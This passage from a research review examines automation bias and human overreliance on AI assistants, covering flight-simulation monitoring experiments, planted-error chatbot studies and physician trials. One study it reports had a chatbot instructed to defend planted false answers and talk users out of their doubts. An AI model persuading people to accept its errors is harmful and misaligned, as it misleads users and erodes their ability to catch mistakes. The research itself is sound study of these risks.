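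The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the theory behind it. The researchers used BERT to estimate what people would believe about these eight models, rather than asking them, and tested each model on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The differences at the 99% threshold are also tiny. When α is that large, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions the model gets wrong, so people's estimated belief in those wrong answers was only a point or two higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca.

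The researchers also divide each model's score by the highest it could have reached. This makes models with different error rates comparable, but it removes most of GPT-4's advantage from making fewer errors. At the 99% threshold, the table mainly compares how well people would anticipate a typical error, not the total harm from all the errors. A user with a lot at stake could still be safer with GPT-4 than with Alpaca, even though she would be no better, and possibly slightly worse, at telling which of its answers to doubt.

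That is already a problem for disclosure. If their expectations don't become more accurate as models improve, users will still need someone to tell them where the errors are.

### Whether errors stay with the hard questions

Users can't safely trust an AI assistant with easy questions and check it only on hard ones. If they could, that rule would solve much of the problem, because they could apply it to any request without a list of the assistant's limits.

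Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*). They compared earlier and later models from several families on tasks of varying difficulty, such as addition and anagrams. Questions that people found easier were also easier for the models, so difficulty is a useful clue to whether an answer is right. But even on easy questions, the larger and more heavily trained models made errors, and people checking the answers could not be relied on to catch them.

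The type of failure also changed. Earlier models often avoided a question, for example by giving an irrelevant reply, so users could at least tell that something was wrong. Later models more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people frequently overlooked such errors on hard questions. Users who follow the rule to check hard questions are therefore checking where errors are most common but also hardest for them to recognise, and they miss some errors on easy questions. These models are several generations old, so the error rates are out of date, but the objection to the rule still applies as long as an assistant makes any mistakes on questions that look easy.

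Software can predict a model's errors better when it uses a finer description of the task than "easy" or "hard". In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate each question on 18 scales for what it demands, such as particular kinds of reasoning or knowledge. They use these ratings to predict whether a model will answer correctly, and their predictions are better than those from embedding-based methods, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task.

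Users cannot rate each request on 18 scales before typing it, but an assistant's maker could combine such predictions with a model of people's expectations, like the one Vafa's team built. The most valuable statement of limits would cover the tasks on which people expect the assistant to succeed but it often fails. The automated method of Mozannar and colleagues already searches for such cases, but it needs data on how people behave in each task. A model of their expectations might partly replace that data.

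### How long a statement of limits stays true

A maker's statement about what its AI assistant cannot do may soon be wrong, even if it was accurate and well chosen when written. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of AI reasoning, released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of interactive environments that people can solve. The best score by a leading model was 0.50%, as the foundation recalculated it in April. In September the foundation reported a score of 62.7% for a newer model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two scores are comparable because both come from a setup that gives no maker's model special treatment.

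On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the software connecting it to the test also used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. A statement of limits may therefore need to specify that software as well as the model, though users of an ordinary assistant rarely know much about the software or the model.

Some weaknesses last longer. AI makers compete on public tests like this one, but not on the Kleding case. Butler Snow's warning to its lawyers was still correct almost two years later. Users can't tell from a warning's age whether it still holds.

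Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out, so their results do not show that current assistants would choose the wrong brand for Kleding. A firm that had put "GPT-4 fails at this kind of case" in its 2023 training would have had to repeat the test with each new model. Otherwise, its consultants might keep doing work by hand that the assistant could do well. They might also find that one warning was outdated and stop believing the rest. Outdated statements about strengths are more dangerous, because if an update made an assistant worse at something, users would still be relying on it with the maker's encouragement.

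A maker can reliably report what share of a set of tasks a particular version of an assistant got right on a given date, but users need a rule about the request they are making now. Narrower rules are more likely to be accurate, but users have to learn more of them. A broad rule is easy to remember, but what assistants can do is so uneven that the rule will be wrong about many of the tasks it covers.

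Instructions about how to work should stay useful longer than descriptions of what a model can do. For example, a consultant could read the interview notes and choose a brand before asking the assistant. Following that advice does not require knowing which cases the model gets wrong. More than four in five consultants chose the right brand when they worked without GPT-4. In the German trial of symptom advice, most people whose first decision was correct kept it when the advice was wrong. Nobody tested this procedure at BCG, and it would take up much of the 7 to 12 minutes that GPT-4 saved.

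## Operators watching for automation failures while busy with other work

The BCG consultants could give the Kleding case their full attention, so that experiment can't show how well people watch a tool while doing other work. Aviation psychologists began studying that problem decades ago, because automation had given pilots more to supervise on top of flying. In most of their experiments, participants knew that the automation could fail.

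### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested whether people would notice faults that an automatic routine missed. In the experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, steering and managing the fuel by hand while the routine checked the gauges for faults.

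*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 participants. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one of four pointers drifted out of place. The automated routine usually detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it within four seconds. When the routine failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault corrected itself.

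The researchers told participants that the routine was not completely reliable and instructed them to supervise it, deal with whatever it missed, and focus on steering and fuel.

For half of the participants, the routine's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of 16 faults in each ten-minute period for some and 9 of 16 for the others. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both halves therefore faced the same number of failures on average.

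In the first ten minutes, the two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly. After 40 minutes, the group whose automation varied in reliability was catching more than 80% of the failures, while detection stayed low in the group whose automation had constant reliability. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

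When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had to attend to steering and fuel, even though they had been told to expect failures.

### Why rare failures are hard to catch

Each failure in the simulation was visible for ten seconds. When the routine missed 2 faults in ten minutes, a failure was visible for up to 20 of the 600 seconds, so a glance at a random moment had at most a 1 in 30 chance of catching one. When it missed 7, the chance was about 1 in 9. If a system failed once in ten hours and the failure was visible for ten seconds, the chance would be 1 in 3,600. Each glance takes the same time away from steering, so looking is less worthwhile when failures are rarer.

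A reliable system also gives operators fewer chances to notice that they check it too rarely. An operator who has seen nothing wrong for a week may have carefully watched a system that worked, or may have hardly looked at all.

By this reasoning, participants should have watched the routine that missed 7 faults more closely than the one that missed 2. The 1992 report found no significant difference between the two. Parasuraman and his co-authors had expected consistency to matter because of Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*. This is a mindset that forms when a person first meets a device and grows stronger each time the device behaves the same way. A routine that changes every ten minutes keeps that mindset from becoming established. But only about six people worked with each constant failure rate, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the rate itself.

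### A warning that people believed

Some participants might have heard the warning about the routine without believing it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, covers experiments she ran with Kathleen Mosier that measured both what people believed and what they missed.

Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, and also responded to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave directions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions for another six. The researchers told these participants that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

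The aid still improved performance overall. The table gives the average numbers of correct responses, some calculated from the reported errors and totals.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong directions | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

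People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. (The report's discussion gives the accuracy of people with the aid on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of 6 is 59% accuracy.) They also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong directions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Participants underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but they put the figure at 81% on average, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directions by about as much. They had received and remembered the warning, and if anything believed it too strongly, so the problem was not a lack of information, which would have been much easier to fix.

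Participants who thought the aid had given more wrong directions made fewer errors of both kinds. (One sentence in the report states the reverse, but its table of correlations does not support that.) But participants gave these estimates after the flights, and those who checked the aid often would have noticed more of its wrong directions. Frequent checking may therefore have caused their doubts about the aid, rather than resulted from them.

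Errors were more closely related to participants' belief that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44) and follow more wrong directions (0.66). A person can believe that an aid errs one time in five and still rely on it to monitor the gauges.

### Telling people about automation bias

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether better instructions would help. The 144 students worked either alone or in pairs, with one of three kinds of training:

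- The first group learned that they *could* check the aid's directions against the map and gauges.
- The second group learned that they *must* check every direction.
- The third group received the same instruction to check, and also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them.

For half of the participants in each group, the word "Verify" appeared with every direction from the aid.

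| Training | Wrong directions followed, out of 6 | Unannounced events missed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 | No significant difference between groups (1.85 on average) |
| Must check | 3.31 | |
| Must check, and learned about automation bias | 2.59 | |

Only the training on automation bias significantly reduced commission errors, by about a third compared with the basic training. Participants who received it still followed 43% of the wrong directions. The instruction to check everything had no reliable effect by itself, and neither did the word "Verify", which appeared whether the direction was right or wrong.

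Telling people about their own habits apparently helped more than giving them another instruction. They may have taken the instruction more seriously once they knew why it was necessary. The experiment can't show which part of the explanation helped.

The same training did not measurably reduce omission errors, although it had told people to watch the gauges even when the aid was silent. In these cases the aid gave no wrong direction for them to doubt, so they had to keep watching the gauges the whole time while also steering.

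Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone, although both members were responsible for monitoring. The second member also had multiplication problems to solve, so neither was free to watch the gauges. Two other lawyers at the firm, who were reading for other things, also missed the false citations in Alabama.

### Being told of failures and experiencing them

If a message is too weak to change what people do, experiencing an automation failure during training might work better. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. The students also had to record a reading every minute and react quickly to a symbol that appeared at unpredictable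 times.

All 23 participants in the analysis heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. About half also experienced two missed alarms in training, and the experimenter made sure they knew about both. For the rest, the aid worked perfectly in training. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

At that first missed alarm, 80% of the people who had only been told about failures did not notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The groups were tiny (roughly 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11), but the difference is statistically significant. By the second missed alarm, the gap had almost gone (22% against 18%). The first group had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from its training.

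Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of participants followed it. The two groups did equally badly. They had recently seen the aid miss two faults, but did not check its diagnoses more thoroughly as a result.

Earlier work by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found the opposite pattern. Trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. Only 21% of participants in that work, published in full in 2008, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012).

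When one function of a system fails, people seem to lose trust in that function but keep trusting the others. That is sensible if the functions are independent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include a failure of each main function. This would be practical for an aid that raises alarms and makes diagnoses, but an AI assistant does so many things that a trainer could stage only a few of its failures. A lawyer who has caught an invented citation in training may be no more careful with a deposition summary.

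Someone also has to reveal the staged failures. The students learned from missed alarms because the experimenter pointed them out or the spacecraft's condition soon became critical.

### Attention as the common cause

A complacent operator may stop watching a gauge, while an operator with automation bias may decide to accept an automated system's wrong diagnosis. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on both problems and explains them in terms of attention. The paper attributes complacency to manual tasks competing with the automated one for the operator's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

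The experiments on wrong diagnoses fit this account fairly well. In the spacecraft simulation, about 80% of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings that would have disproved it. They had put less effort into checking, much like the operators who looked at the gauges too rarely.

The other 20% had opened every reading they needed but still followed the wrong diagnosis. According to Manzey and colleagues, an operator may see the contradiction and decide to trust the aid, or may look at the reading without taking it in. More checking would not have helped these people, just as looking at the road did not help the drivers who hit the obstacle.

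It is less clear where the withdrawn attention goes. In another experiment in the 1992 report, automating one of the three flight tasks improved people's performance on some of the others, as one would expect if it freed attention for them. The benefit faded with practice. But Skitka's students steered no better with the aid than without it, and found the session just as hard. They seem to have watched the gauges less without any measurable benefit elsewhere.

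Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is true if they mean eliminate it, since no training in these experiments came close. But reducing commission errors by a third is still worthwhile, particularly when the training takes a few minutes.

### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. An operator with several tasks can't watch everything all the time. Even if she checks a reliable system as often as its failure rate warrants, she will still miss some failures that happen while she is properly looking elsewhere.

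Suppose a participant in the flight simulation glances at the gauges every 20 seconds. Each failure lasts ten seconds, so she catches about half. When the routine misses 2 faults in ten minutes, each glance has a 1 in 30 chance of finding a failure, so it is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching one is more than 30 times the harm that looking away does to her steering and fuel management. The researchers did not tell her how to weigh the two, and they had told her to focus on the other tasks, so someone who missed half of the failures may have been doing just what they asked.

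To tell whether operators are complacent or are sensibly checking the automation only some of the time, a study has to record where they look as well as which failures they miss. It also needs a standard for how often they should look, based on how often the system fails, how long a failure stays visible, how much time looking takes from other work, and how much harm a missed failure does. An operator who looks less often than the standard is complacent, even if she catches every failure. She can also meet the standard and still miss a failure by chance.

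Bahner and colleagues used a simulation that hid each reading until the participant clicked on it, which let them record every reading a participant checked. For each diagnosis, they listed the readings a person would need to verify it. During the nine faults that the aid diagnosed correctly before its first mistake, participants who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of these readings on average, and those who later followed it opened 49%. This difference existed before the aid had made a mistake, so bad luck can't explain it.

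This is good evidence that the less thorough checkers took a greater risk, but it doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because the standard was complete verification every time, however long it took. Someone with two other tasks might reasonably skip some checks after a run of correct diagnoses.

Their objection is stronger for missed alarms. People who noticed the first missed alarm had not looked at the readings significantly more often beforehand than those who didn't. With so few participants, a real difference could have gone undetected, but whether people noticed may have depended partly on timing.

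The original flight experiments can't settle the dispute either, because they measured whether participants detected failures but not where they looked. One result does fit poorly with the view that people sampled sensibly. Participants did not catch a significantly larger share of the failures when the routine missed 7 faults in ten minutes than when it missed 2, though the groups were small.

Whether disclosure helps depends on which of the two explanations is right. If people check an assistant's work less than its error rate warrants, telling them the rate accurately could in principle lead them to check more. If they already check about as much as is useful, telling them will either change nothing or take time from work where it would be better spent. It would then be better to make checking quicker, for example by linking a citation to the text of the ruling.

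### Planted errors in a chatbot's answers

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did with their mouse and keyboard while a chatbot gave them false information. The 77 participants, recruited from two universities, worked online with an assistant based on GPT-4.

Participants did three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt. In the quiz, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the assistant and once without. They also summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had given the assistant a wrong ranking for the quiz, 11 errors for the summary and 20 for the trip. For example, the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, but the assistant said it flushes out cells.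 If a participant questioned an error, the assistant defended it.

For the summary and the trip, the researchers scored overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work. For the quiz, they compared rankings made with and without the assistant. They then used software to group 10- to 60-second stretches of activity and looked for patterns that went with high or low scores.

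In the trip task, high scorers typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit them. Low scorers pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. In the quiz, some high scorers went back to the assistant for each item they ranked, while low scorers tended to read its answer and then complete the ranking themselves.

Low scorers also tended to read the summary and trip tasks on their own before using the assistant. Several reported having a rough idea of what they wanted before they asked for help. This resembles reaching a provisional answer first, which might have helped the consultants. But Liu and colleagues did not assign anyone to read the task first, and more careful people may tend both to score low and to read first.

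In the quiz, one small group paused for a long time before questioning the assistant, then accepted its answer. They apparently had doubts, but they took them to the assistant, which the researchers had instructed to justify the error. On the question about the moon, for example, it could explain that matches were crucial because oxygen was limited. A real assistant might have corrected itself, so the experiment shows that an assistant can talk people out of their doubts, but not how often this happens.

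The patterns can't show when an error got through. Each stretch of activity received the participant's score for the whole task, so a minute spent pasting a correct paragraph counted as overreliance if the same person left errors elsewhere. The patterns are better evidence of how overreliant users tend to work than of what causes a particular mistake.

The study also cannot show what a heavier workload does, because it had no comparison group with more time or fewer tasks. All participants were under some pressure, since the researchers chose the time limit and difficulty so that participants would need the assistant, told them to use it, and warned that careless work might reduce their pay.

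### A month of help with the news

A warning to check an assistant's answers helps only people who can check them. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (2026) describes a study in which that ability declined. For four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were genuine. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but in the fourth week their accuracy on new items without it was 15 percentage points lower than before the study began.

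About a quarter of all participants felt they were getting better at detecting false news while their performance declined, so they would have had no reason to take extra care. An operator who misjudges the aid can learn its error rate from the maker, but the maker can't tell users how much their own judgment has worsened.

One participant said the chatbots had emphasised checking a story across several sources but had not taught much about examining the images. This advice was correct, but it did not give the participant the skill to judge the images alone.

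Guided questions from the chatbot were associated with better independent judgment afterward than direct answers were. They also took longer, so a busy user is likely to prefer direct answers.

The decline is a tentative finding. The study used only about 50 news items. MIT News mentions no group that judged news for four weeks without any AI, so tiredness or harder items could explain part of the drop. As far as the MIT News account shows, the study also did not vary how busy people were.

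### From the cockpit to the chat window

Neither study of language models tested divided attention, so its effect on people who use assistants is still an inference from studies in simulated cockpits and control rooms. The inference is plausible because checking an assistant's answer takes attention from the user's other work, just as checking a gauge takes attention from steering. For example, a lawyer has to stop writing a motion to look up a citation.

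But an answer stays on the screen, unlike a failed gauge, so a busy user can check it later if she remembers which answers she left unchecked. She also asked for the answer and is usually reading it, so she doesn't have to notice an event in a corner of the display. For both reasons, workload could have less effect in a conversation than in the flight simulation.

Users more closely resemble these operators when an assistant works through a long task by itself while they do something else. They then have to notice failures without any alert, and Skitka's training had no measurable effect in that situation.

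Researchers could test the inference directly by planting errors in an assistant's answers, giving half of the participants a second task, and telling half of each group where the errors were likely to be. Recording which sources people opened would help show whether busy users had stopped checking altogether or had checked only the answers they were warned about.

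## Physicians trained in AI literacy who receive wrong advice

The BCG consultants had half an hour of training and Skitka's students had a few minutes, so a longer course might protect people better. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan have run three randomized trials with physicians who had already completed a course on language models, which lasted 20 hours in one trial. These physicians could also use their medical knowledge to judge an assistant's advice, which laypeople asking about a headache or a blood thinner usually cannot do.

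In each trial, the physicians had about 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Graders scored the answers as percentages, based on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence the physician gave for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

### What access to a model added

The researchers first tested whether trained physicians diagnose better with a language model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 physicians completed this trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. After the training, the researchers randomly assigned physicians to use either a language model alongside conventional reference sources or those sources alone. Physicians with the model scored 71.4% on average, and those without it scored 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the gain was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval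 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

Both groups in the trial had taken the course in AI literacy, so the trial measured how much the model helped trained physicians but can't show how much of that help depended on their training. In *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, the summary of a talk about the trials, Qazi nevertheless attributes the 27.5 points to the course.

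An earlier trial, in which physicians took no comparable course, suggests that the training is valuable. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians conventional resources and gave some of them GPT-4 as well. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it gained only about an eighth of what they could have. In the Pakistani trial, physicians who used the model gained 27.5 points and the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than they did, so they gained about 70% of the possible 39 points.

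Training may explain part of this contrast, but the two trials also differed in their physicians and cases. Without a model, the Pakistani physicians scored much lower than those in the other trial (43% against 74%), so they had more reason to accept its suggestions.

Their higher scores also don't show that they used the model critically. A physician who copied the model's answers without reading them would have scored about 11.5 points higher, on average, than the trained physicians who consulted it. The researchers had to give trained physicians bad advice to find out whether they would reject it.

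### Wrong advice in three cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial conducted between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each of the six cases came with a recommendation from GPT-4o, which the physicians could consult or ignore. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in three of them. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

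Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians whose advice contained errors were also less often right in their first choice of diagnosis, at 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

These averages appear to cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors. If the physicians who saw errors did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, their first choice was right in about 62% of the altered cases despite the wrong advice.

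Some physicians may have been unaffected by the wrong advice because they didn't read it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those who consulted it, a drop of 14 points across the whole group means a drop of about 20 points among them.

### Misled by the advice or left without help

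The trial's comparison group received error-free advice, according to the preprint, NEJM Clinician and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning. The trial had no unassisted group, so Qazi's talk summary is wrong to describe the 14 points as a drop "relative to unassisted physicians".

The mistake matters because physicians with wrong advice would do worse than unassisted physicians only if the advice misled some of them. But they did worse than physicians who received good advice, which could happen even if nobody was misled.

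If a physician recognises all three errors, ignores those recommendations and solves the cases alone, she isn't misled, but she also loses the help that her colleagues in the other group receive. In the earlier trial, that help raised scores by 27.5 points per case. Losing it in half of the cases would lower her average by about 14 points, which equals the entire observed drop.

This calculation uses a figure from a different trial. Scores were higher in the trial with planted errors, so its cases may have been easier. If so, help would have raised scores less, and the errors would account for more of the drop. The calculation shows only that the 14-point gap does not measure how much harm the wrong advice did.

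Studies that record doctors' answers before and after the advice provide clearer evidence of harm, because they compare those answers with what the same doctors decided unaided. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study from 2021, 50 general practitioners judged skin lesions and then saw information that supposedly came from an AI. When the information was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct treatment plans fell by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by almost 6 points.

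Given this evidence, some of the Pakistani physicians probably followed the planted errors. If so, 20 hours of training did not remove their automation bias.

### The missing arm

The trial can't show whether training reduced the bias, because every participant was trained. If the errors would have lowered untrained physicians' scores by 28 points, the course halved that loss. If they would have lowered scores by 14 points, the course made no difference, and if by 8, it did harm, perhaps by making physicians too confident in their ability to evaluate the advice. Sánchez also objects that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

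The missing arm is a group of untrained physicians who receive the same cases and the same advice. Let *C* be the average score with correct advice and *W* the average score when some of the advice is wrong, with the subscript 0 for untrained physicians and 1 for trained ones. The reduction due to training is

(*C*₀ − *W*₀) − (*C*₁ − *W*₁).

The Pakistani trial measured only the second bracket.

This reduction could be misleading by itself. If training made physicians reject all advice, the gap between *C*₁ and *W*₁ would close because *C*₁ had fallen, and patients would be no better off. A trial therefore has to report all four scores. It should also include trained and untrained physicians who receive no advice, to show how much wrong advice harms people and good advice helps them.

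The researchers would also have to assign the training at random, because physicians who volunteer for a 20-hour course may already be more careful, or more enthusiastic about AI, than those who don't. The untrained group could take the course after the test, so that nobody is denied it. A stricter comparison would give that group 20 hours of practice in diagnosis without any mention of AI, to test whether any benefit comes from the extra hours of study.

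Such a trial would have to be much larger than the Pakistani one. The confidence interval around the 14-point drop implies a standard error of about 2.9 points. If a trial of as many untrained physicians were equally precise, the difference between the two drops would have a standard error of about 4.1 points (2.9 × √2). With 88 physicians in total, the difference would have to be about 8 points to be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point reduction in the drop, the researchers would need about 320 physicians, not counting any who receive no advice.

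None of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review compares trained with untrained clinicians. Sánchez worked alone in selecting the studies and excluded preprints, so such a comparison could exist elsewhere. In the more recent *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students in a classroom exercise heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked on a diagnosis with a chatbot. They did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence, but the exercise included no students who had missed the lecture, so we can't tell whether the lecture helped.

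The content of the course matters too. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment on how physicians respond to advice, suggested showing them a tool's strengths and weaknesses on a library of selected test cases. This training would be much closer to the lessons on failure patterns than a general course on evaluating output, and the same trial could include it as a third kind.

However, planted errors are a poor test of such lessons, because researchers choose where to put them and they may not resemble the mistakes GPT-4o makes by itself. A physician who knew which diseases GPT-4o tends to miss would have no advantage if the researchers had altered its advice about other diseases, and might trust the altered advice more. To test knowledge of a model's weaknesses, researchers would have to use cases that contain its real errors.

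### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

The Lahore group next tested whether a prompt at the moment of decision could help physicians who had already taken a course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 trained physicians evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The physicians could again choose whether to consult the recommendations, three of which contained planted errors.

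Both groups received the same recommendations, but one group also saw a *nudge*, a cue meant to influence a decision without restricting it. The nudge reported, at the top of the panel, how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. Below that, a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light showed how much confidence to place in each recommendation.

According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the software chose the colour by averaging confidence ratings of the recommendation from three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy were 80%, ratings of 95, 70 and 60 would average 75 and produce a red light. Ratings of 100, 100 and 97 would average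 99 and produce an orange one. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Everyone in the trial had at least ten hours of training, so the nudge improved scores beyond what training had achieved. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the interval ranges from a negligible gain to a very large one.

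The 7.6-point gain is an average over the cases with correct advice and those with wrong advice. If the nudge helped only where the advice was wrong, the gain there was about 15 points. But a reassuring light could also have led physicians to accept good recommendations they would otherwise have ignored. The combined average therefore doesn't show whether the nudge reduces acceptance of wrong advice, which is what the researchers wanted to learn. The gain does make it unlikely that the nudge simply scared physicians away from the model, because they would then have lost its help in the three cases with correct advice.

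The trial also can't separate the effects of the accuracy figure and the light, the two parts of the nudge. The light seems more likely to have helped, because it was a signal about one answer and could differ between right and wrong recommendations. The accuracy figure was a general disclosure about the assistant. It was the same for every case and described ChatGPT's performance on standard tests. Half of the recommendations in this trial were wrong, so any test accuracy well above 50% would have made the advice sound more reliable than it was.

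The lights were probably more accurate in this study than they would be in a hospital, because the researchers planted the errors by altering the recommendations. GPT-5.1 was therefore rating claims that it might never have made itself. It may well be confident in an error of its own, and the other two models may share the mistake if they learned from similar material. The average would then be high, and physicians would see a reassuring colour next to a wrong diagnosis. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted wrong advice much less often when it came with a different reassuring cue, a citation that seemed to support it.

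### Knowing medicine and knowing the tool

The Pakistani physicians knew something about language models, but an expert may be able to catch an AI's errors just by knowing the subject. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. They assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

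| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly mattered when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misread most of these mammograms.

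The experienced radiologists were also better at distinguishing wrong suggestions from correct ones. The very experienced rejected 17.7% of the correct suggestions and corrected 45.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 20.3% and 19.8% for the inexperienced. A general warning could not have taught them to make this distinction.

It is unclear how much of the falls in accuracy the wrong suggestions caused because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not test radiologists without AI. The 14-point drop in Pakistan has the same weakness. Radiologists reading the same 12 mammograms unaided might also have made errors, since some of the mammograms may have been hard to categorise. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than from the systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result.

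In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch proposes remedies that include displaying the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons. A physician who understands how the system reasons can recognize which recommendations to doubt, then use her medical knowledge to work out whether they are wrong and what the right diagnosis is. Without that understanding, a specialist may see no reason to check them.

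No experiment described here varied both kinds of knowledge, so their relative importance is unknown. Knowledge of AI may not be enough, though. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. If physicians defer to confident advice from any source, a course that covers only language models won't address the whole problem.

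Experts can also be too sceptical. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their diagnosis. When the AI disagreed with them, professors of otology accepted its recommendation 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. But the AI was usually right in these disagreements. Of the 26 times a professor rejected its recommendation, the final diagnosis was correct only 11 times. Rejecting advice more often would have helped the professors more in the mammography experiment, where the suggestions were made up.

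A study of skin disease in *Nature Medicine* suggests that expertise protects against wrong AI advice better than the mammography results imply. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts tended to trust a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, while primary care clinicians were resilient to wrong ones. The clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. The contrast between the groups may be partly due to their different tasks, since non-experts decided whether a mole was cancerous and clinicians had to list the diseases that could explain an image.

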